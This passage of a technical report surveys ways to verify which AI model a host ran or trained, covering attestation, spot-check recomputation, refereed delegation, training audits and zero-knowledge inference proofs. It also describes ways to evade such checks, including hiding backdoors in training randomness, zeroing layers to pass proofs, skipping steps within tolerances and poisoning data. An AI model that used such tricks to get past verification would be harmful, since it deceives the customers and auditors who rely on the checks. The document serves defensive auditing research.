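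The chip makers do not dispute the finding. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel thanks the researchers and repeats that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position, and NVIDIA lists physical attacks among those its system does not protect against. Intel and AMD gave the same reply in September 2026, when another group disclosed a physical attack that can forge reports on Intel's system (SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*). Those researchers said that no simple software update would fix it. Schambach and colleagues nevertheless say their system should withstand physical probing of memory, which Intel does not promise for the processor it runs on.

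The chip makers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a cloud server worries about intruders, other tenants and remote administrators, and it trusts the cloud company to keep the building secure. Allen and colleagues describe such products as essentially collaborations between the chip maker and the cloud operator. But when the hospital uses attestation to check the host, the host it is checking is also responsible for the building's security.

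The risk of physical tampering depends on the host. A large cloud company would have to send staff to tamper with servers to save money on the scan tool. That is much harder to excuse than an undisclosed change of settings, and the savings would be small, so attestation still makes cheating considerably harder there. An anonymous reseller with its own equipment doesn't face these obstacles, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't reveal where the machine is.

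The developer is in a weaker position than the hospital. A leading model's weights are worth a determined effort to steal, and the thief needs to succeed only once. If a forged report is discovered, the hospital can stop using the host. The developer can refuse to release more keys, but it can't recall weights that somebody has already copied.

Keys built into a chip are also hard to replace. Ansari, citing an industry group, notes in the hardware paper that the owner has to replace the chip if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 make this problem more urgent. Schambach and colleagues sign their application-level reports with a scheme based on Curve25519, one of the algorithms now in doubt, but they could change that part in software.

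Ansari argues that because no chip will resist every attack, hardware used to check on its owner should aim to reveal tampering, as seals and inspections do for nuclear material. For the scan tool, that would mean sealed servers and an inspector with the right to visit the host unannounced. A hospital would struggle to arrange this alone, but a group of hospitals or a regulator might manage it. The alternatives are to repeat some of the host's work on another machine or to demand a mathematical proof that doesn't depend on a trusted chip.

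## Checking a run by repeating part of it

A checker who has a copy of the model's weights can run part of the host's work again and see whether the results agree. This needs no special chip in the host's machines. It can also take far less computation than repeating all the work, because a host that cheats often will probably have cheated somewhere in the part the checker repeats.

### The odds of catching a cheat

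Suppose the integrator wants to check the host that runs its scan tool. For every scan, the host saves the answer and some of the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes. At the end of the day, it sends the integrator a commitment to all these records, commonly the final hash of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the host hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. The host can't later change a record without changing that final hash. After a day with 1,000 scans, it can prove that any one record was in the tree by supplying ten other hashes.

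The integrator picks some scans at random only after the host has committed to its records. The host then opens the records for those scans, and the integrator runs the same scans through its own copy of the tool. If the host learned the selection before committing, it could run the right model on only those scans.

Let s be the share of bad records and k the number of records the integrator checks. One random check misses with probability 1 − s, so k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching the host at least once is therefore

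P = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

If the host used a cheaper model for half its scans, 20 checks would miss this about once in a million audits. If it used the cheaper model for a tenth of its scans, 20 checks would miss this in about 12% of audits.

| Share of bad records | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9999% | 7 |
| 10% | 87.8% | 44 |
| 1% | 18.2% | 459 |
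| 0.1% | 2.0% | 4,603 |

The total number of scans doesn't appear in the formula, so 20 checks reveal as much about a million scans as about a thousand. A host that cheats to save money has to do it often, which makes it easy to catch, but someone who falsified a single patient's report would almost certainly go undetected.

The formula also assumes that the checker always recognises a bad record and never mistakes a good one for bad, neither of which is easy with neural networks.

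### Why honest machines disagree

Rounding can stop two honest people from producing the same quantised file, and it also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503. The format cannot store that number, so it is rounded to −65,504 and the total is 0.

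A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips combine them in different orders, which can change the result. Badash and colleagues computed the same short sum of products on two NVIDIA chips and got 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100. Results can vary even on one machine, because a server handles several customers' requests together and the number of requests changes the order of the sums. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and got 80 different answers.

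Training amplifies these differences. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of GPU can have about the same overall accuracy but make very different predictions. Two honest training runs could therefore produce scan tools that disagree about particular patients.

A checker that required identical numbers would accuse almost every honest host that used a different chip from its own. To avoid this, it can either tolerate small differences or require every machine to do the arithmetic in the same way.

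### Tolerating small differences

The checker feeds the host's finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers at each position. If the copy wrote a new answer instead, one different token could change everything after it. Reusing the host's answer is also quicker, since a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write new ones in sequence.

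Estimates of how much time or computation checking saves differ widely. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) says, citing earlier work, that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking takes about 1% of the original run's computation, but its formula counts only the prompt's tokens, although the checker processes the answer's tokens too. Karvonen and colleagues' figure of three to five times faster is the safest to plan with.

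TOPLOC makes a small fingerprint of the activations. Every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer. Ong and colleagues chose the largest because small activations often come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. The host finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 values and stores its coefficients. The coefficients take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the last-layer activations of an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

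The checker recomputes the activations and accepts the answer if the differences stay within fixed limits. One measure compares the digits of each number on a scale from 0 to 127. On this measure, the worst average difference between honest runs was 6.3, and the limit was 10. In tests on three models, no honest run failed, even when host and checker used different GPUs. The test caught every swapped model and every hidden instruction, including one to advertise a vitamin supplement to anyone who asked about health. But the margin was small for 8-bit weights, and Ong and colleagues doubt that the method can reliably detect them across different machines.

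A host can also write the report with a cheap model and then run the genuine model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. The host would save only part of the cost, but the hospital would still get the cheap model's report. Karvonen and colleagues guard against this by checking how the host chose each token.

Models choose tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called a seed. In a common method, the software adds a random number to each token's score and prints the token with the highest total. If the host and the checker use the same seed, they add the same random numbers. The checker then computes

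gap = (score of its own choice + noise) − (score of the host's choice + noise).

After "a small", the scan tool's log-probabilities were −0.11 for "nodule", −2.53 for "scar" and −3.91 for "opacity". Suppose the seed gives them noise of 0.2, 2.9 and 0.5. The totals are 0.09, 0.37 and −3.41, so an honest host has to print "scar", which has the highest total. A host that printed "nodule" would have a gap of 0.28 (0.37 − 0.09). A test that uses only the text would not flag "nodule", because it is by far the most likely word.

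Rounding occasionally changes which token has the highest total when two totals are almost equal, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens. When the host was honest, more than 98% of its tokens matched the checker's exactly. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit models from genuine ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits to save resources was harder to detect and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version of the method compares compressed activations instead of tokens. It detected 4-bit weights with only two tokens and sent 25–75% less data than TOPLOC.

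These results depend on which differences the checker agrees to ignore. For one model, the honest output of a popular software package differed from the reference about as much as output produced with the memory compression did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main comparison. When they pooled the remaining honest machines, their standard score still could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

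Hosts have their own reasons to run such checks, such as catching bugs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Making every machine compute alike

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the company Gensyn's software library RepOps, which makes every chip add numbers in the same fixed order. An honest result then matches bit for bit, so the checker can apply the stricter test of comparing hashes with no tolerance.

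The fixed order leaves parts of the chip idle. On an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, RepOps made a 1-billion-weight Llama model 58% slower at answering and 67% slower at training. On an A100 with more memory, an 8-billion-weight model took about twice as long to answer with RepOps as without it.

Gensyn later applied the idea to a whole training run spread over many machines. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a model with 1.6 billion weights, its training data and code, and a saved copy from every 100th step. Anyone can replay one step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. Nobody could replay the whole run on one such computer, so the scheme needs many volunteers, and outsiders must still trust Gensyn about any step that no one has replayed. The random numbers all follow from a seed and a position in the run, which would leave a trainer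 little room to use the trick that Goldwasser and colleagues described, hiding a backdoor in the choice of random numbers.

Badash and colleagues keep the GPU at full speed and imitate its rounding on an ordinary processor. Their program reproduced every large matrix multiplication they tried on three generations of NVIDIA chips, provided the person checking knew which chip the host had used. A model also contains other operations, so the program is not yet a complete checker.

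### Two hosts and a weak referee

Exact arithmetic also helps a customer who can't repeat much of the work. In refereed delegation, the customer gives the same job to two parties. If their results match, the customer accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

Suppose two companies each fine-tune the scan tool for 8,000 steps and return different weights. Both started from the same weights, so their runs must have diverged at some first step. In Verde, each company sends the referee hashes of its model at 20 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The companies repeat that stretch and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and one more round leaves a single step. In total, each company repeats about 5% of its training.

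The companies then list hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first mismatch. The companies agree on that operation's inputs but disagree on its output, so the referee performs the operation to see who is right. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The guarantee requires at least one honest party. If both companies return the same wrong result, no dispute arises. If they return different wrong results, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's result. Arun and colleagues warn against choosing parties that might collude or share a fault, for instance because both rent the same data centre. The customer also pays for the job at least twice, and reproducible arithmetic slows it down.

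### Judging rival claims about accuracy

Repeating a computation shows that the host ran the tool correctly, but the tool may still miss nodules. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the referee's role to judging accuracy. Two competing parties, one of them honest, help a referee with few resources choose the more accurate of two models.

One example is software that predicts how proteins interact, where checking a prediction takes a laboratory experiment. A hospital choosing between two scan tools has a similar problem, because confirming a nodule may take a biopsy. If the tools' accuracy differed by only one percentage point, the hospital would need thousands of confirmed diagnoses to find out on its own which was more accurate.

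The hospital selects the scans with the rivals' help and asks both vendors to report the true diagnosis and each tool's answer for every scan. Wherever the reports conflict, one vendor must be wrong. The hospital checks one conflicting entry itself, so it confirms at most one diagnosis. It then discards all the reports of the vendor that got the entry wrong and calculates both tools' accuracy from the other vendor's reports.

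Canetti and colleagues also prove a stronger result for very accurate models, where a sample would rarely show the small differences between them. The judge can pick a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any small ε, using only one confirmed diagnosis. But the rivals' work can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method avoids this.

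This is a mathematical result, and nobody has tried the protocol on medical software. It assumes that an honest vendor knows the true diagnoses, which real vendors often don't. If both vendors overlook the same nodule, their reports agree and the hospital has no disagreement to check.

### Auditing outsourced training

Besides returning wrong answers, a provider paid to fine-tune a model could skip training steps, use a cheaper base model or add its own training examples.

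In 2021 Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves copies of the model during training and a verifier repeats some of the stretches between them. According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier picks the stretches where the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training mostly makes small changes. In 2023 Fang and colleagues, including all seven people who had proposed the method, published attacks on it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

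One weakness was the tolerance for rounding differences. Honest rounding errors go in all directions and largely cancel, so over 1,000 stretches they might add up to about 30 times the error of one. A cheat can make every deviation point the same way, moving the weights 1,000 times as far as one deviation would, and each stretch still passes. A cheat who knows that the verifier looks for large changes can also keep each change small.

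*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which divides training into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The provider saves the values passed between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer chooses blocks at random, and a program in a trusted execution environment on the provider's premises repeats them. The program reports only whether the results match, so the weights stay secret.

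The recording added 11–28% to the training time of a 14-billion-weight model, depending on the block size, and took up 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Repeating one block took 30 seconds to two minutes on an ordinary processor.

Jin and colleagues calculated the detection rates from the spot-check formula and did not measure them in live attacks. If the provider skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time. If it poisons a tenth of the training examples, checking 20% of the blocks at random catches it only 36% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks, all of them where the data enter the model, catches it 98% of the time. If it alters a tenth of the weights in a single step, it affects so few blocks that checking half of all blocks catches it only 50% of the time.

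AFTUNE compares results within a tolerance, and Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make harmful changes small enough to stay within it. In training, harmful changes were far larger than the rounding errors. But in inference with 16-bit numbers, the two could be about the same size, so Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check answers.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) avoids tolerances by running the training deterministically and requiring an exact match. The provider reports how much the model's error and weights changed at each step and seals these figures before the audit. The auditor then makes about four-fifths of its checks on the 15% of steps that look most unusual, and chooses the rest at random.

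In one test, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and planted three faults. An auditor picked ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, because the provider had reported no change in the weights but the weights in the auditor's copy had changed. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

The method saves time only if the cheating looks unusual. When a provider quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, the method cut the audit time by 49% with five bad steps and by 67% with ten. When a provider skipped five updates, the bad steps looked ordinary and the audit took 38% longer than a purely random one. In each case, Xia and colleagues set the number of checks to give at least a 90% chance of picking a bad step. They could do this only because they had planted the faults and knew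 how many there were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

The provider also has to train in the deterministic mode. This mode and the recording together slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13–50%, depending on the length of the training texts. The auditor needs the same type of chip and software. An exact match would not reveal harmful examples already in the agreed dataset.

### Who can check when the weights are secret

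The auditor in Xia and colleagues' method has access to the model and the training data, and the checkers in TOPLOC and DiFR need the weights. Customers can therefore use these methods on open-weight models but not on closed ones.

The scan tool is closed, but the integrator has its weights and doesn't run the machines, so it can check the host for the hospital. The hospital can draw the random sample itself, which doesn't require the weights and stops the integrator from warning the host what will be checked. The hospital still has to trust the integrator to report a failure by its own supplier, and trust it with the patients' scans.

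When the developer is also the host, no outsider has a copy of the weights. The developer could give one to an independent auditor, but each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Using a second host and a referee has the same problem, because the second host needs the full weights and the referee may need some of them.

Jin and colleagues put the checker on the provider's premises, inside protected hardware. As with any attestation, the customer must trust the chip maker and anyone with access to the machine. Other researchers want to replace the repeated run with a mathematical proof. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the host commits to its activations and then proves randomly chosen segments of the run, which leaves the rest unchecked. *FlashProve-Next* aims for a proof about the whole answer that anyone could check on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

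## Cryptographic proofs that a given model gave an answer

A host can prove which model wrote an answer without showing anyone the weights. It first publishes a commitment to the weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, answer and proof can check this on an ordinary processor. The customer doesn't have to trust the chip maker or the owner of the building.

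Such a proof should be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest host can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a host whose answer did not come from the committed weights can almost never produce one that passes. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

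Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose one layer of the scan tool has a weight matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and its input is a matrix X with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The host claims that the product C = WX has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The checker could multiply W by X again. It is cheaper to pick a random vector r and test whether

W·(X·r) = C·r.

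With r = (1, 3), X·r is (23, 31), and W times that is (85, 193). C·r is also (85, 193), so the claim passes. If the host had written 44 instead of 43, C·r would be (85, 194) and the check would fail.

For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications and the product itself only 8. But multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². When n is 4,096, the product takes 69 billion multiplications and the check takes 50 million, about 1,400 times fewer.

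The host must fix C before it learns r. If it knew r was (1, 3), it could change the second row of C to (40, 51), which also gives 193. A wrong row differs from the right one by some (d₁, d₂), and it passes only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0. If d₁ is not zero, only one value of r₁ satisfies this for any given r₂, and if d₂ is not zero, only one value of r₂ does for any given r₁. If r₁ and r₂ can each take p values, a wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in p chance of passing. With 64-bit numbers, p is about 18 billion billion.

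This check still uses W, which the host wants to keep secret. A method called the sum-check protocol gets round that. The checker picks random multipliers for the rows of C, say (1, 2), and for its columns, say (1, 3), and combines all four entries into one number, 1 × 85 + 2 × 193 = 471. The row multipliers turn W into (7, 10) and the column multipliers turn X into (23, 31), so the host has to show that 7 × 23 + 10 × 31 = 471. It sends the coefficients of

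g(x) = (7 + 3x)(23 + 8x) = 161 + 125x + 24x².

The first product is g(0) = 161 and the second is g(1) = 310. The checker confirms that they add up to 471. It then picks a random x, say 2, and asks the host for the two factors there. They are 13 and 39, and their product, 507, equals g(2). A host with a false total would have to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of x, so a random x almost always reveals the difference.

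The checker needed only one number from the weights, 13, which is a combination of all four. The host has to prove that 13 is the correct combination of the weights it committed to, and it can do this without revealing the weights themselves. Each round of the protocol halves the number of products in the sum, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

Even blended values reveal a little about a model's weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that does not hide these values, and estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. To prevent this, zero-knowledge systems add random masks to everything the host sends.

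In practice the checker isn't online to choose random numbers. The host derives each number by hashing everything it has committed to so far, and anyone can recompute it later. A dishonest host can change its commitment slightly and try again until it gets numbers that let a false proof pass, so designers have to keep its chance of success negligible even after an enormous number of attempts.

### Turning a model into exact arithmetic

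Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed prime, as a clock wraps round at 12. If the prime were 7, 2 and 9 would count as the same number, and a host could substitute one for the other. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, so every step needs a proven bound on its totals to rule out wrapping.

Some steps in a model are neither additions nor multiplications, such as softmax, which turns the model's scores into probabilities. *NanoZK* (2026) replaces such functions with 16-bit lookup tables. The host then proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table, which is much easier than proving that an exponential function was computed correctly. The proofs for a 12-layer model came to about 83 kilobytes.

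The builders also have to fix every rounding decision in advance, which produces an integer version of the model. For one run of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-weight model, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers and makes about 700 billion table lookups.

### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had published. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token.

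The host commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment and then one proof per request. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 18.8 megabytes. Checking it takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and still takes 17 seconds on 24.

Proving is much slower than checking. One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, so a request of about 1,000 tokens takes roughly nine seconds. Solberg notes that the prover works in batches of 24 requests, so a batch takes almost four minutes at that speed. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model on eight H100s with the serving software vLLM, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, specifies that the comparison is with processing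 prompts. Generating tokens takes more compute than reading them, so the ratio for a whole request would be lower.

FlashProve is still more than 5,000 times faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model.

Anthropic's team wrote the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and proved that it is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. They have no such proof for the fast C++ verifier, though it agreed with the Lean version on every test, or for the program that generates the cryptographic proofs. A person still has to check that the Lean statements describe the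 system in the paper and the code.

FlashProve relies on hash functions. Some older systems, such as zkLLM, use commitments built on elliptic curves, which several of the signature schemes that came into doubt in December 2026 also use. A customer who keeps proofs for years, perhaps in case of a lawsuit, has reason to prefer hash-based proofs.

The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens and supports only mixture-of-experts models. The scan tool reads images, and a chest scan with hundreds of slices would almost certainly exceed that token limit. The prototype hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could reveal information about the weights.

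By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the one the model ranks highest after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser rule, with no measurable loss of speed. A hospital checking a draft report would need this setting, because proving the last token doesn't authenticate the ones before it. Solberg adds that a reply the host cut short still passes as a shorter reply, so the check would not reveal a missing last paragraph.

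Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to use FlashProve, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Ticong found that the public code is labelled an unmaintained research artefact.

### Proving one request in a hundred

A host could reduce the extra computing by proving only a sample of its answers. If a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as processing the prompt, proving 1% of requests would still add 72% to 94% to the computing needed for prompts. To keep the increase to 5%, the host could prove only about one request in 1,400 to 1,900.

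Auditing 1% of a million 1,024-token requests requires 10,000 proofs. At FlashProve's speed, generating them takes about 26 hours on one H100, and they fill 188 gigabytes. Checking them all on one processor thread takes about 58 hours.

Proving a fixed number of answers is more efficient than proving a fixed percentage. By the spot-check formula, 44 random checks give a 99% chance of catching a host that cheats on a tenth of its answers, however many answers there are. Those 44 proofs need about seven minutes of GPU time (more if the host can't fill its batches of 24). As with repeated runs, the hospital has to choose the sample itself, after it receives the answers. It also has to draw the sample from its own requests, because a host could be honest with the customers who check and cheat the others.

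If a proof is made after the fact, the host needs to have kept whatever the proof requires, and the contract has to treat a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise a host that cheated could blame the missing proof on a technical fault.

### The proved model and the served model

FlashProve proves that an answer came from an integer version of Maverick. Hosts normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that ordinary graphics processors use, and the two versions do not always produce the same word.

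Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the choices of FlashProve's integer model, and Ticong reports that no reply matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. Solberg reports that the integer model disagreed with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position about once in 1,100 tries at the lower rate, so finding no matches among 192 replies is unsurprising.

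A mismatch is therefore not evidence of cheating, because an honest host that serves the ordinary model can't produce a strict proof for most of its replies. The looser setting lets the reply depart from the top-ranked token within limits that somebody has to choose. Ticong notes that passing this test doesn't establish how the text was generated. With wide enough limits, a similar but cheaper model might pass too.

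The host could instead serve the integer version itself, as Solberg does. His system proves a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the point where the reply stops. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba, takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The integer version writes new tokens about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version for one customer at a time, and 79% as fast for 32 at once. But it takes about 2.7 times as long to read the prompts, so with 32 customers its overall speed was about 58% of the 8-bit version's.

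The integer version also loses accuracy. For Qwen2.5-32B, it picks the same top token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions, and its error on a standard text-prediction measure is 8.3% higher, compared with 0.7% higher for an ordinary 8-bit version. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad knowledge test and within 1.7 on school mathematics. The text-prediction figure may therefore exaggerate the practical loss, but nobody has measured the effect on a scan tool. The hospital would have to run its acceptance test on the integer version, because that is the model the proofs would cover.

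### Proving a sample of the computation

Full proofs are hard to use because they take a long time to produce and require switching the model's arithmetic to integers. A host can shorten the proving time by proving only part of each run. In a method by Anchuri and colleagues, the host commits to all the intermediate values and then opens a few random paths through the network. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on a small image classifier and a 7-billion-weight Llama model, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

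*Seal, Then Sample* applies a similar idea to Llama-2-70B and proves 5 of its 163 blocks in about 21 minutes. Only three of the five are picked at random from the model's interior. If a host cheated in a tenth of the interior blocks, three picks would find a bad one 27% of the time. The random numbers for the selection must come from outside the host, because a host that derives them by hashing can find a favourable selection in 12.5 milliseconds. These figures come from *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project that the independent researcher Liang Song published in November 2026.

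FlashProve-Next keeps the model in its native floating-point form. The serving software runs as usual, with small additions that record the numbers passed between steps. Afterwards the host commits to the record and proves a random sample of the steps. The proof recomputes each sampled step from the inputs the machine actually used and checks whether the recorded output is within a rounding limit. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't accumulate across the model. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest steps failed the check.

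The proof can also cover the hidden system prompt and the limit on the model's reasoning. It would then catch a reseller that cut back the reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues suspected had happened.

Song set the default tolerance at one half. A host may skip or falsify just under half of the computation in every response, or replace just under half of the words, and the proof will still pass. If half the steps are bad, 105 random samples all miss them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A host that tries 2⁶⁴ different commitments then has about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success, less than one in a trillion. The proof draws 105 samples from each of three pools (the work on the prompt, the work on the answer, and the chosen tokens), for a total of 315. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth would require 691 samples per pool, and proving would take 6.6 times as much work.

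Song defends the default by arguing that real cheating affects much of a response. If a host routes a request to a cheaper model, every step is bad. If it quantises every weight matrix to 8 bits, 68% of the steps fail the direct check, and all of them fail once steps that depend on bad steps also count as bad. This is a fair argument about hosts that want to save money, but it doesn't help a hospital worried about tampering. Someone who changed "nodule" to "scar" in a draft would alter far less than half of it, and the design explicitly excludes such changes.

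The method counts dependent steps because a host could otherwise skip layers and record zeros as the inputs to their matrix products. Those steps would pass, since any matrix times zero is zero. In one test, this saved 38% of the computation, while the direct check flagged only about 0.01% of the computation as bad. The method now traces each step back through three earlier ones, which catches this version. A more elaborate version, which wipes most of the prompt's internal record above an early layer, still passes. Song estimates that it could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while only 4% of the computation registers as bad, and treats it as too exotic to defend against. Its effect on the answers has not been measured.

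The tests are small. The main proof covered Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 0.6 billion weights, and used 153 samples chosen with random numbers from an outside source. A proof for a 4-billion-weight model used six samples. In a separate test on the smaller model, the checker accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered system prompt. Song has not yet shown that the newest and fastest version of the prover hides everything it should.

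| | FlashProve | Solberg's system | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main test (weights) | 400 billion | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| What the proof covers | Integer version, one token by default | Integer version, whole reply | Native version, random samples |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 72–94 times prompt processing | 41–50 times | About 103 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB | 8.4 MB |
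| Time to check | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes, by design |

The three baselines differ, so the proving times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve-Next takes 103 times as long as inference, which is no faster than a full proof of the integer model. Song also relies on proving only about 1% of responses to keep the total proving time manageable. Recording slowed a 4-billion-weight model by 1% to 13%.

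### Whose weights are in the commitment

A valid proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights, but not that those weights belong to the advertised model or perform well.

A host can prove that its answers came from the weights it committed to and still run a much smaller model than it advertised. Gong, Liu and Li described this in 2026 as the Hollow-LLM attack, which Song summarises. Suppose a host announces an architecture with 80 layers and commits to weights that nobody else can see. In most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, so if the host fills 60 of the layers with zeros, those layers add nothing and it can skip them. The proof is valid, but the customer pays for 80 layers and gets 20. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because the proof shows only that the answers came from the committed weights, and the customer also needs to know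 that all 80 layers contribute to them.

The customer therefore needs someone to link the commitment to a model whose quality has been measured. In Solberg's system, anyone can easily do this for an open-weight model by recomputing the commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, Ticong advises customers to get the commitment's identifier from a trusted party, because an identifier supplied by the service under test is not an independent reference.

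An assessor who tests a closed model through its API can demand a proof with each answer. If all the proofs refer to the same cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the test score applies to the model with those weights, and the assessor doesn't need to see them. A hospital that later receives an answer with a proof against that commitment knows that the tested model wrote it, provided the proofs cover each whole reply. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out this use as technically feasible and commercially useful, since an auditor could see when a change to the model had invalidated earlier evaluations.

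FlashProve's commitment to a model's weights covers about 16 million proved requests, after which the host must repeat the setup. If the new commitment has a new identifier, someone has to confirm that the weights behind it are unchanged. A busy service that proved every request would have to repeat the setup often, while one that proved 1% would reach the limit after about 1.6 billion requests.

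### Proofs of training

In principle, the same mathematics could prove a model's provenance. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure, and prove that the procedure produced the committed model. An integrator that secretly started from another company's model could not prove the history it claimed.

Cost has kept proofs of training far from practice. Zero-knowledge systems have mostly dealt with inference or with fine-tuning small adapters. Training also runs the model backwards to work out how each weight should change, updates the weights, and repeats this over the whole dataset. If proving took 70 times the computation, as it roughly does for inference, a developer that spent 100 million dollars on training would have to spend 7 billion on the proof. Few developers would accept an overhead of more than a few per cent, so for now a customer who wants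 evidence about training has to rely on repeating parts of the run or on attested hardware.

Even if a proof of training took little compute, it could not show that the scans came from nine clinics or that the patients agreed, only that the integrator trained on a particular file of scans. It would also have to cover the source of the random numbers to rule out the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

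## Independent assessors and the user's own duty to check

Proofs, attestation and repeated runs can show the hospital which model read its scans, but not whether that model is good enough. Someone has to test the model and report the result to people who didn't see the test. An independent assessor, a body other than the developer, host or user organisation, can do this once for many customers. In some sectors, supervisors expect the user organisation to do this itself.

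### How an outside assessment works

Suppose the integrator hires a laboratory to assess version 4.2 of the scan tool. They first agree on the scope, which covers the version, claims and conditions of use. The claim that the tool finds 90% of nodules is too vague to test until somebody specifies the scanners, the patients and the smallest nodule that counts.

They then agree on access. The laboratory might only be able to query the model through an API, or it might also see the weights, the training records and the integrator's own test results, and interview staff. It should run some tests that the integrator has never seen, because an integrator that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. The laboratory then drafts a report, lets the integrator correct factual errors and issues its conclusions. The public may get a shortened version if the full one contains trade secrets.

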